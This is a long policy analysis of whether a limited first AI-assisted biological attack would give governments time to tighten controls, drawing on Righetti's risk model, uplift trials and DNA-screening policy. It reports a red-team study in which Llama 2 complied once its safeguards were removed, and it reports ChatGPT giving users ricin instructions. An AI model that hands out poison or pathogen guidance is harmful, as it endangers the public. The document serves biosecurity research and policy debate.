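# Whether a first AI-assisted biological attack would leave time to tighten controls

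## What the case for tightening later assumes

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether artificial intelligence, particularly the large language models behind chatbots, could help people carry out attacks they could not have managed alone. They also disagree about whether to limit the most capable models before anyone is harmed, or to leave them mostly alone for now and tighten controls if harm appears.

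The strongest case for waiting is that an attacker needs more than a chatbot's advice to make anyone ill. They also need materials, equipment and services, and governments can tighten the rules for the businesses that sell them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also change what the model will answer, sometimes within hours. Supporters of waiting argue that early restrictions would immediately burden students, vaccine researchers and small firms, and would rest on guesses about which model or material will matter. A first incident would show which ones did. Air travel became safe in much this way, as investigators studied each crash and regulators rewrote the rules based on what they found.

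Early restriction has real costs, although nobody has measured them well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies that directly addressed the economic value of openly released AI models when they looked for them in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The closest figure they found was a 2024 estimate that open-source software as a whole will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

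### Which controls leave room for later

The case for tightening later assumes that someone can make rules or safeguards stricter after they are in place. Whether that is possible depends heavily on how people access the model.

People can use a hosted model only through its developer or another provider. Every question passes through that company's computers, so the company can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Anthropic could report these cases because the conversations ran through its own service.

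An open-weight model is different because anyone can download its weights, run the model privately and modify it. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Özcan and colleagues write that such models "come with no undo button". A government can forbid the next release, and a website can take down its copy, but neither step affects the copies already on private machines. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. Licence terms do little to stop them, because a developer has trouble enforcing a licence against people whose use it cannot see.

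The most frequently discussed control outside AI is synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. The United States has just made its version stricter. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), was meant to encourage suppliers to screen and to have federal research funders require grantees to buy from suppliers that did. The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for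 at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding.

So the control changed without an attack, but slowly. The policy appeared 15 months after its deadline and does not take full effect until October 2027. As NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank) points out, it also does not cover privately funded buyers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace American screening practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describe what followed as "a progression of reactive steps". The trigger in 2002 was a laboratory demonstration, which offers some reassurance to people who want to wait, because it suggests that rules can change in response to something less severe than deaths.

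The alternative to tightening later is prior restraint, a limit imposed before any harm has occurred. The main example in AI is withholding a model's weights. An example in biology is the policy on high-risk research that the US government adopted in July 2026. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy accepts "that there are categories of research too risky to pursue" (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Prior restraint does not depend on a warning, but the people who impose it have to act on a forecast and will sometimes restrict work that would never have hurt anyone.

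### Five conditions

For later tightening to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to go right, in this order:

1. The first attack is limited. If it is itself the catastrophe (a decisive first attack), no later rule can prevent it.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Investigators understand that it was deliberate and that the attacker had help from an AI model.
4. Governments or companies change the rules in response.
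5. The new rules bind before the next serious attempt, and they bind on whatever the next attacker would use.

A limited attack that people recognise in time to tighten controls is a warning event. A failed attempt or a foiled plot can also be one, which helps the case for waiting because the warning could then come without any deaths.

If any one of the five conditions fails, the next attacker would still face the old rules, even if the other four hold. Doctors may mistake a handful of cases for a natural outbreak. Police may catch the attacker and never learn that he used a model, because he ran it on his own computer and wiped the disk. A legislature may hold hearings and pass nothing, or it may pass a good law on hosted models when the next attacker already has an open-weight one.

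Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is likely.

Defenders of waiting have a fair reply, which is that a missed warning need not be the last one. Let c be the chance that any given attempt is catastrophic, and let r be the chance that a limited attack leads to binding rules before the next attempt. Each attempt then ends in catastrophe (with probability c), in binding rules (with probability (1 − c) × r), or in no change, in which case the world waits for the next attempt. Only catastrophe and binding rules end the sequence, so the chance that the rules come first is

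(1 − c) × r / (c + (1 − c) × r).

With the same 80% figures, c is 0.2 and r is 0.8 to the fourth power, about 0.41, and the result is roughly 62%. That is much better than 33%, but still low when the other outcome is mass death. If only one attempt in fifty is catastrophic, the result rises to about 95%. None of these inputs is a measurement. The formula also assumes that the new rules work and that the odds stay constant from one attempt to the next, which makes waiting look safer than it is if attackers' tools improve in the meantime. The result depends heavily on c. People can learn from air crashes because no single crash can end air travel. Whether the same is true of biological attacks depends on what the attacker uses.

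### Toxins, pathogens and contagion

For this question, biological weapons fall into three groups. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin (from a plant) and botulinum toxin (from a bacterium). They make people ill without infecting them. Non-contagious pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, infect people but rarely or never spread from one person to another. Contagious agents, such as the viruses that cause smallpox and influenza, do spread from person to person.

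Toxins and anthrax harm only the people exposed to the release, so the amount released and the number of people it reaches limit the number of victims. An anthrax attack could still be a disaster for a city, but a small release stays small. A contagious agent has no such limit because it can spread from patient to patient. If each patient infects more than one other person on average, the outbreak reaches take-off, the point at which it sustains its own spread, and its final size then depends little on how much the attacker released. If each patient infects fewer than one, the outbreak dies out. The same modest release can therefore end in a few cases or in a pandemic, which is why Vesti.bg's *Новата опасност*, relaying the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes the consequences of agents that pass between people as hard to predict.

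Whether tightening later would help also depends on whether the agent is contagious. Controls tightened after a first attack with a toxin would come too late for its victims but in time to protect everyone else. Once a contagious agent is spreading, however, the first attack is still going on while lawmakers meet, and stricter rules on DNA orders would not protect people the virus has not yet reached. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) note in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took over a year.

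Chemical weapons often act within seconds or minutes, but the effects of biological weapons may take hours, days or weeks to appear. An attack with a contagious agent could therefore be well under way before anyone had a reason to look for it. The claim that a first attack would leave time to act is plausible on its face for toxins and non-contagious pathogens, but it needs a separate argument for contagious agents.

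### Who takes which side

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, states the case against early restriction most clearly. It followed a year of alarm in which some experts had called for a ban on open-source language models. ITIF argued that closer study had weakened the grounds for alarm. It cited a January 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the "current generation" of language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. It also cited an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in what people could do compared with using other sources. ITIF concluded that a ban on open models "would have been a severe overreaction" and preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an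 attacker uses.

Governments have since moved partway towards the rules that ITIF preferred, as the new American screening policy shows. The evidence against the alarm is now dated, because RAND's conclusion covered only the models available at the time. Later findings on uplift are mixed. An analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that models often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial.

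ITIF asked for evidence before controls are tightened, and tests can supply that evidence, so its position doesn't require an attack first. Some developers use test evidence in if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard once a stated condition is met, usually when testing reveals a certain capability.

Gopal and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or SecureBio, had argued the other side in 2023. They asked 17 people to pose as would-be bioterrorists and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The version with its safeguards intact almost always refused, while the one that outsiders had altered to remove them nearly always tried to help. No participant got a complete plan in the one to three hours allowed, and participants lost much of that time to facts the models had invented.

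The exercise is a weak measure of uplift because it was small, it had no comparison group working from the internet alone, and the team graded the results against its own checklist. It mainly tested whether a model's refusals survive the release of its weights, and it showed that they do not. The blunt questions were meant to simulate how a future model with near-perfect safeguards would respond, refusing every dangerous request. The result does not depend on how capable the models of 2023 were. The team conceded that those models had "arguably" not yet crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but predicted that later ones would.

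Their remedy was also milder than a ban. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, whoever carries it out, and should have to insure against it. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear this kind of liability. Insurers would charge more to cover the release of a model with greater biological capability, so developers would face higher premiums before any attack happened.

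Özcan and colleagues hold a similar view of the timing. They accept that nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they do not treat this as evidence of safety, and they warn that "waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could be a costly mistake". They would let developers open models in tiers, as risk assessments allow. This approach would restrict models before any harm occurs and loosen the restrictions later, so someone would still have to judge how much evidence of safety is enough.

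The two camps largely agree on screening synthetic DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for compulsory screening signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts that industry support among the reasons screening has gained ground in both American parties. Kevin Esvelt, the senior member of the Gopal team, welcomed the November policy, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, while Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one tool among many and asked for more money for vaccines and hospitals. The remaining disagreement is about the models, mainly the open-weight ones, where a mistake is hardest to reverse.

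### No attack so far

As of 21 November 2026, no AI-assisted biological attack with casualties was publicly known. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that in October Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, described AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons as "not yet realised", though he gave it more weight than any other form of misuse. There is also no public evidence that an AI system has started a weapons project on its own initiative, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

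*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots of all kinds in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Other cases resemble a biological attack without being one. In a lawsuit described in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, an American man claims that his wife planned to poison him with help from ChatGPT, which she had asked about a toxic plant. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case for lack of evidence, and even if the claim is true, it concerns only one household.

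In 2025, police in India investigated a doctor and several others on suspicion of planning to produce ricin. The suspects had allegedly put questions to chatbots and AI search tools. Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. If any of these cases counts as a warning event, it is this one, but ricin does not spread from person to person.

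## What a first attack would probably be, and the odds that it is small

The suspected ricin plot in India fits an old pattern. Most people who have tried to acquire a biological weapon have failed, and no terrorist is publicly known to have succeeded with a contagious agent. Going by the past, the first AI-assisted attack would probably involve a toxin or a non-contagious pathogen and hurt few people or none. But past attempts are a weaker guide to what people will do once they have better tools.

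### The record of attempts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) collects the most useful public figures. Righetti wrote it at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, to estimate how much AI could raise the chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic.

One of his sources is a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists 581 attempts, and the terrorists obtained the weapon in 263 of them, or 45%. For biological agents, they succeeded in only 26 of 130 attempts, or 20%. Individuals acting alone obtained a biological agent in 10 of 48 attempts, about the same rate.

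Success here means only obtaining the weapon. Hurting people with it takes further steps, and terrorists often fail at those too. Righetti notes that only about a quarter of terrorist attacks of all kinds in Europe, and about a tenth in the United States, killed anyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and people than any lone attacker, failed several times to produce biological weapons and then made the nerve agent sarin instead.

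Most terrorists also have little reason to want an epidemic. They want attention for a cause, and a bomb gets it with less work. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which would not spread back to their own supporters.

These figures cover only attempts that somebody noticed and made public. An attacker who obtains a weapon is more likely to come to light than one who gives up after a month, so the true success rate may well be below one in five. The true number of attempts is probably much higher than the recorded one. American police forces, for example, do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop locally. Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend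 to use ricin.

A bigger problem is that the people in the database chose among weapons they thought they could make. Some experts told Righetti that Aum Shinrikyo and the American letter bomber Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been within their reach. A review of past cases for his report found about two people with science degrees over some thirty years who might plausibly have switched to an epidemic agent if they could. So the record contains very few attackers of the most dangerous type, and none of them had the means. It is a fair guide to what a typical attacker would do with slightly better help, but a much weaker guide to what a rare attacker who wants mass death would do with much better help.

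### What the models added in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that directly measured how much better that help had become by mid-2025. Its 153 participants from around Boston were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without supervision on tasks like those needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

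The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, and the models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist.

Most specialists had expected different results. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

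With only nine completions, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In an analysis designed after the fact, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, but it does suggest that the models helped people get started.

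The trial could overstate or understate what AI would do for a real attacker. The organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find for himself. But the participants had only eight weeks to do the work and four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group given AI models never showed a model a picture of their work. A patient attacker could take longer, although few would. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month, about a third would last three months and about 8% a year.

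How long the result stays reassuring depends on why the models helped so little. Many biologists stress tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. A chatbot cannot easily supply it, and participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. But SecureBio and RAND also found wrong advice in the participants' conversations, and took it as a sign that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. AI companies can fix wrong advice more easily than they can make up for missing tacit knowledge. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that newer models seem less likely than the ones his team tested to invent plausible but false genetic sequences.

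### Stronger models since then

AI models already help novices a great deal on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answered about 5% of a set of difficult biology questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI models. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored about 28%, while leading experts had averaged 22% on the portions they took.

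The models have kept improving. SecureBio, which designs many of these tests, examined a pre-release model in April 2026 and found that it outscored every human expert on questions of expert knowledge. Its results on tasks that required a series of steps were strong but less conclusive. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many of the older test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk.

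High scores on computer-based tests do not establish how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, since models were already beating most experts on such tests when the novices in Boston were failing with their help. Torres's team scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Until someone publishes such a trial of current models, nobody can be very confident how far the mid-2025 finding still holds.

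Sceptics can also point to tests with trained people. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex experiments, but every protocol still contained an error that would have made it fail. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. This argument is strong for beginners working alone, but weaker if models make fewer mistakes or the user knows enough to catch them.

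Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, claimed that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial is evidence against that claim for beginners, but it did not test people with training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, adds that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices completed the work at all.

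A bioengineering researcher writing for the security magazine War on the Rocks in October 2026 took a position between the two. The researcher argues that AI tools cannot yet invent a virus from nothing and that every realistic route to a release still requires a trained technician, though tens of thousands of people have that training.

The chance of a warning also depends on who gains most from AI. If models mainly embolden beginners, there will probably be failed attempts before a successful one, but there may be fewer to learn from if models mainly help trained biologists.

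### Righetti's estimate

Righetti's model multiplies six factors. He starts with the number of people who have the education and money to try (A). He estimates what share could rebuild a known virus in a laboratory (L), what share of those would also overcome practical obstacles such as supplier checks and the police (O), and how many would try in a given year (R). The product of these four is the expected number of releases a year. The last two factors are the chance that a release spreads widely (E) and the number of deaths if it does (D).

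He estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where AI changes an estimate, the table gives the value without AI help and then the value with it.

| Factor | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could rebuild a known virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
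| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | about 65% | about 26% | about 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The group of biologists without AI help includes about 20,000 capable people (150,000 × 20% × 65%). If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of a release from this group is about 0.6% a year. For every group, Righetti assumes a 20% chance that a release takes off and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. Allowing for uncertainty in every factor, he puts the baseline chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

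With AI help, Righetti's estimate rises to 1.05% a year, with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%. This is for a hypothetical case in which a trial finds that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to rebuild a real virus within three months, and a panel of security experts rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed no such gain for the models of mid-2025, though it could not quite rule one out. The top of its 95% range for the core tasks is 2.62 times the internet-only rate, or about 17%, a gain of ten percentage points. Those tasks were easier than the ones in Righetti's scenario.

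Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their combined medians were lower, at 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it. The six specialists alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, and some of their ranges did not overlap, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters a slightly different question, how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Among the forecasters who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results of the laboratory trial. Their median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. These figures are of the same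 order as Righetti's but not a fully independent check, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey and also helped with his.

R, the number of people who would try, is the weakest of the six factors. Righetti bases it partly on those two or so past cases and partly on comparisons with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. If he is wrong by a factor of ten, the yearly risk is wrong by about as much. The take-off chance matters more to the argument about waiting, though, because it determines how many failed releases the world would see for each one that succeeds.

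Righetti gets his 20% from three rough guesses, which multiply to 16%. He gives a 40% chance that any publicly known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that an attacker would pick such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread despite quarantines and other countermeasures. His range is 10% to 40%.

He also counts a release as taking off only if it kills at least 10,000 people, a stricter test than sustained spread. An outbreak that killed 3,000 people before health workers contained it would therefore be among the 80% that do not take off. It would be a very strong warning, but only if people realised someone had caused it. The 80% also includes releases that infect nobody, which might leave no trace.

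### How long a quiet spell could last

Righetti's figures imply about a 5% chance each year that someone releases a contagious agent, whether or not it causes an epidemic. This comes from dividing the 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic by the one-in-five chance that a release causes one. Multiplying out the table gives nearly the same answer. The estimate is rough, since at baseline the same division gives 0.75%, while Righetti's own simulation gives about 1%.

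A 5% yearly chance is high for an event of this kind, but it would still leave long periods without a release. The chance of no release would be about 85% over three years, 76% over five and 58% over ten. A release would become more likely than not only after about 13 years.

Quiet years are therefore weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Suppose someone thinks the release rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, and then sees five years without a release. The chance of five such years is 95% at the lower rate and 77% at the higher one, so the odds shift only from 50:50 to about 55:45 in favour of the lower rate. Even after ten quiet years, there would be a nearly 40% chance that the higher rate was the true one. The years since chatbots became popular are even weaker evidence, because most of them passed before any model was close to the abilities in Righetti's scenario.

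By the same arithmetic, anyone who plans to act on the first failed release could be waiting for decades. If the chance of a release is 5% a year and four in five fail to take off, the average wait for a failed release would be more than twenty years. If people recognised only half of the failed releases as attacks, the average would be nearly fifty. An open-weight model that made such attacks possible would have been on private computers for most of that time. A policy of waiting would therefore have to rely mainly on more common warnings, such as arrests, foiled plots and attacks with toxins.

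### Whether the warning or the catastrophe comes first

The chance that the first attack causes an epidemic depends on how many smaller attacks there are for each contagious release. If there are none, the first attack is a contagious release, which by Righetti's estimate has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. If there are five, only one attack in six is a contagious release, and the chance that the first attack becomes an epidemic falls to about 3%. The first attack would probably be small on either assumption.

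A small attack can lead to tighter controls only if somebody notices it, understands that it was deliberate and acts on it. The chance that all three happen is the attack's recognition probability, written d for a contagious release that dies out and d′ for a limited attack of another kind, such as one with a toxin.

For every contagious release there are then, on average, E catastrophes and (1 − E) × d recognised failures. The other attacks add m × d′ recognised warnings. Only these events end the wait. If attacks come in random order, the chance that a catastrophe happens before any recognised warning is its share of them:

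q = E / (E + (1 − E)d + m·d′)

Only E comes from Righetti. Nobody has measured d, d′ or m, and the values below are illustrations.

| Limited attacks per contagious release (m) | Recognition of a failed release (d) | Recognition of a limited attack (d′) | Chance that catastrophe comes first (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

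Without smaller attacks to learn from, q cannot fall below the take-off chance, however alert doctors and police are. If they miss nine failed releases in ten, the catastrophe will probably come before any warning they recognise. The best numerical case for waiting assumes a steady supply of small, recognisable attacks. In the last row, the first event anyone recognises would be a warning about 96% of the time.

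The uncertainty in E matters less than the uncertainty about the smaller attacks. Righetti's range of 10% to 40% for take-off puts q between 0.18 and 0.57 in the second row of the table, but only between 0.02 and 0.09 in the last row.

Whether the last row is realistic depends on what counts as a warning. Five limited attacks per contagious release is a plausible guess. The United States alone has about 0.3 public ricin incidents a year, or six for every contagious release at the 5% rate, and that count leaves out most of the world's attempts with toxins. However, most of those incidents had nothing to do with AI, and they show that a recognition probability of 0.8 assumes a lot. The police recognised the ricin cases as crimes, but a ricin case gives officials no obvious reason to restrict what someone would need to build a virus.

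If only one ricin-type attack in twenty led to controls that would also hinder someone working with a virus, q would be 0.22 with m at 6 and d still at 0.5. That is about the same as if there were no smaller attacks and people recognised every failed release. The argument for waiting therefore requires both that small attacks are common and that governments draw general lessons from them.

### Where the assumptions fail

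Righetti's reasoning suggests that the outcomes of contagious releases are correlated, whereas the formula treats them as independent. He gives a 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, and whether one could is the same for every attacker. If none could, every release fails; if one could, each release has a 40% chance (50% × 80%) of taking off. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a q of 0.23 when d is 0.5 and 0.35 when d is 0.1, assuming no smaller attacks. If every release had an independent 16% chance (40% × 40%), q would be 0.28 and 0.66.

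This correction favours waiting, especially where recognition is poor, but it has two difficulties. First, q is 0.57 or 0.87 if a workable design exists, and nobody knows for certain whether one does. The experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed on this split into two camps, and new research could change the answer at any time, for instance if scientists learned to predict how well a virus would spread. Second, a failed release would be mild evidence that the dangerous designs don't work, so it would give officials some reason to relax, whereas the case for waiting depends on their tightening controls.

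Attempts may also come in bursts. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that news coverage of suicides and public shootings appears to prompt copycats. Suppose that a widely reported release raised the rate tenfold, from 5% a year to about 50%. The chance of at least one more release within the following year would then be about 40%, and the chance of an epidemic about 10%, compared with 1% at the old rate. In a burst, the first attack would therefore make an epidemic more likely before new rules could take effect. However, COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, though lone attackers may respond differently.

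The mix of attackers will also change if AI helps beginners. In the table of Righetti's estimates, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of expected releases at baseline and only about a fifth with AI help. He gives every group the same chance of take-off, but his reviewers thought it would differ between groups. If beginners' releases took off only half as often, at 10%, q would fall from 0.33 to 0.18, assuming no smaller attacks and d at 0.5. Better models could raise q instead. In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses, he raises the take-off chance to 30% and the average number of deaths to 10 million, and q rises to 0.46.

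The assumption that matters most for m is that smaller attacks provide information about the people who would carry out the largest one. Someone who wants as many deaths as possible has no reason to begin with ricin. A member of a doomsday cult, or a lone attacker with no group to protect, might go straight to a contagious agent and stay silent until it was ready. The police would learn little about him from toxin attacks by people with ordinary grievances. Those attacks could still expose gaps in the rules that he would otherwise use, but that would help only if governments closed them. For this type of attacker, the rows of the table with no smaller attacks are more accurate unless the police catch him while he is preparing.

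The formula also does not account for how quickly dangerous abilities spread, which is where AI differs most from earlier technology. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people who could build a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. If that happened over twenty years, the first clumsy attackers might reveal the trend while few others could do the same. But a single release of a strong enough model could cause the same increase in months.

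Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. When Righetti raises only the laboratory success of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness to attack, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000. An AI model that made attacks look easy could raise both, because people are more likely to try something they think will work.

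How much this matters depends on whether anyone can withdraw the ability. In a February 2026 post for METR, which tests AI models, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards when the results call for it. He accepts that the risk may be higher for a few months between trials. But he limits the proposal to releases that companies can reverse, such as hosted models. He also wants the stronger safeguards built before a trial shows the need for them, since they can take months to develop.

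## Signs before an attack: chatbot records, purchases and arrests

The most useful warning would come from a plot that police stop before it hurts anyone. A person preparing a biological attack has to learn what to do, obtain supplies and find somewhere to work, and many would-be attackers also talk about their plans. Other people can notice any of this, but someone has to understand what it means and tell the police in time. Stopping one plot protects people from the next attacker only if tighter controls follow.

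### What lone attackers tell other people

People who plan violence alone often reveal part of their plans. To estimate how many attackers would do so, Righetti drew on three studies of lone-actor terrorism in general. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26% of lone attackers revealed specific intentions about their attacks. Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21% shared some details of a planned attack with others. Hamm and Spaaij (2015) found that 76% showed some kind of leakage, a broad term for letting others learn that one may turn violent.

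The 76% figure is so much higher because it includes vague hints. Police can do little with those, since many people who talk about violence never commit any. A friend or relative who hears about a particular target or weapon has something specific to report, but only about a fifth to a quarter of lone attackers revealed such details to anyone.

Some people who hear such things also keep quiet. In February 2008, a man staying in Las Vegas went to hospital with breathing trouble, and about a week later ricin turned up in his hotel room. Investigators believed he had made it in his cousin's basement in Utah. The cousin received two years' probation for knowing about the ricin and not reporting it, according to CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026).

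Righetti also cites Smith and colleagues (2015), who found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days (just over five years) after their first preparatory act, and that 80% stayed free for more than a year. For terrorist groups the average was 370 days, probably because more people know about a group's plans.

The 1,900 days (about five years) may include long periods with no work on a weapon. The count starts with an early step that may have been minor, and Righetti points out that it is unclear how much illegal activity followed. A few very long cases may also have raised the average, which leaves out people the police never caught. Even so, if police catch only one lone attacker in five within a year, someone who could build a virus in three months with AI help, as in Righetti's scenario, would usually have time to finish before being arrested.

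### Questions put to ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). ChatGPT gave some users patient instructions that a high-school student could follow, and specialists in biology and terrorism later judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities.

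The most worrying exchange began with a question about ricin. According to Antena 3's retelling of the *WSJ* report, ChatGPT gave detailed instructions and the user then said they intended to kill their parents. Mediafax, another Romanian outlet, reports only that the user said something about killing their parents. OpenAI banned this account too, again without telling the police.

OpenAI replied that it refers conversations to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. If Antena 3 describes the ricin exchange accurately, it is hard to see why the conversation fell short of that standard, since it involved a poison, a method and two intended victims. The company may have known something about the user that made the threat less credible. Mediafax also reports that people familiar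 with such exchanges could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing what the chatbots would say.

OpenAI does report some users. HeadTopics' *KI im Dienste des Terrors* puts the number at more than 200 in the third quarter of 2025, for illegal or violent uses of all kinds. That figure may be unreliable, because HeadTopics took it from the Daily Mail, which drew on documents from a British public inquiry.

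OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for a year. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the company rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. OpenAI may have had test results that justified the lower rating, but on this account, repeated small warnings did not stop it from relaxing its assessment.

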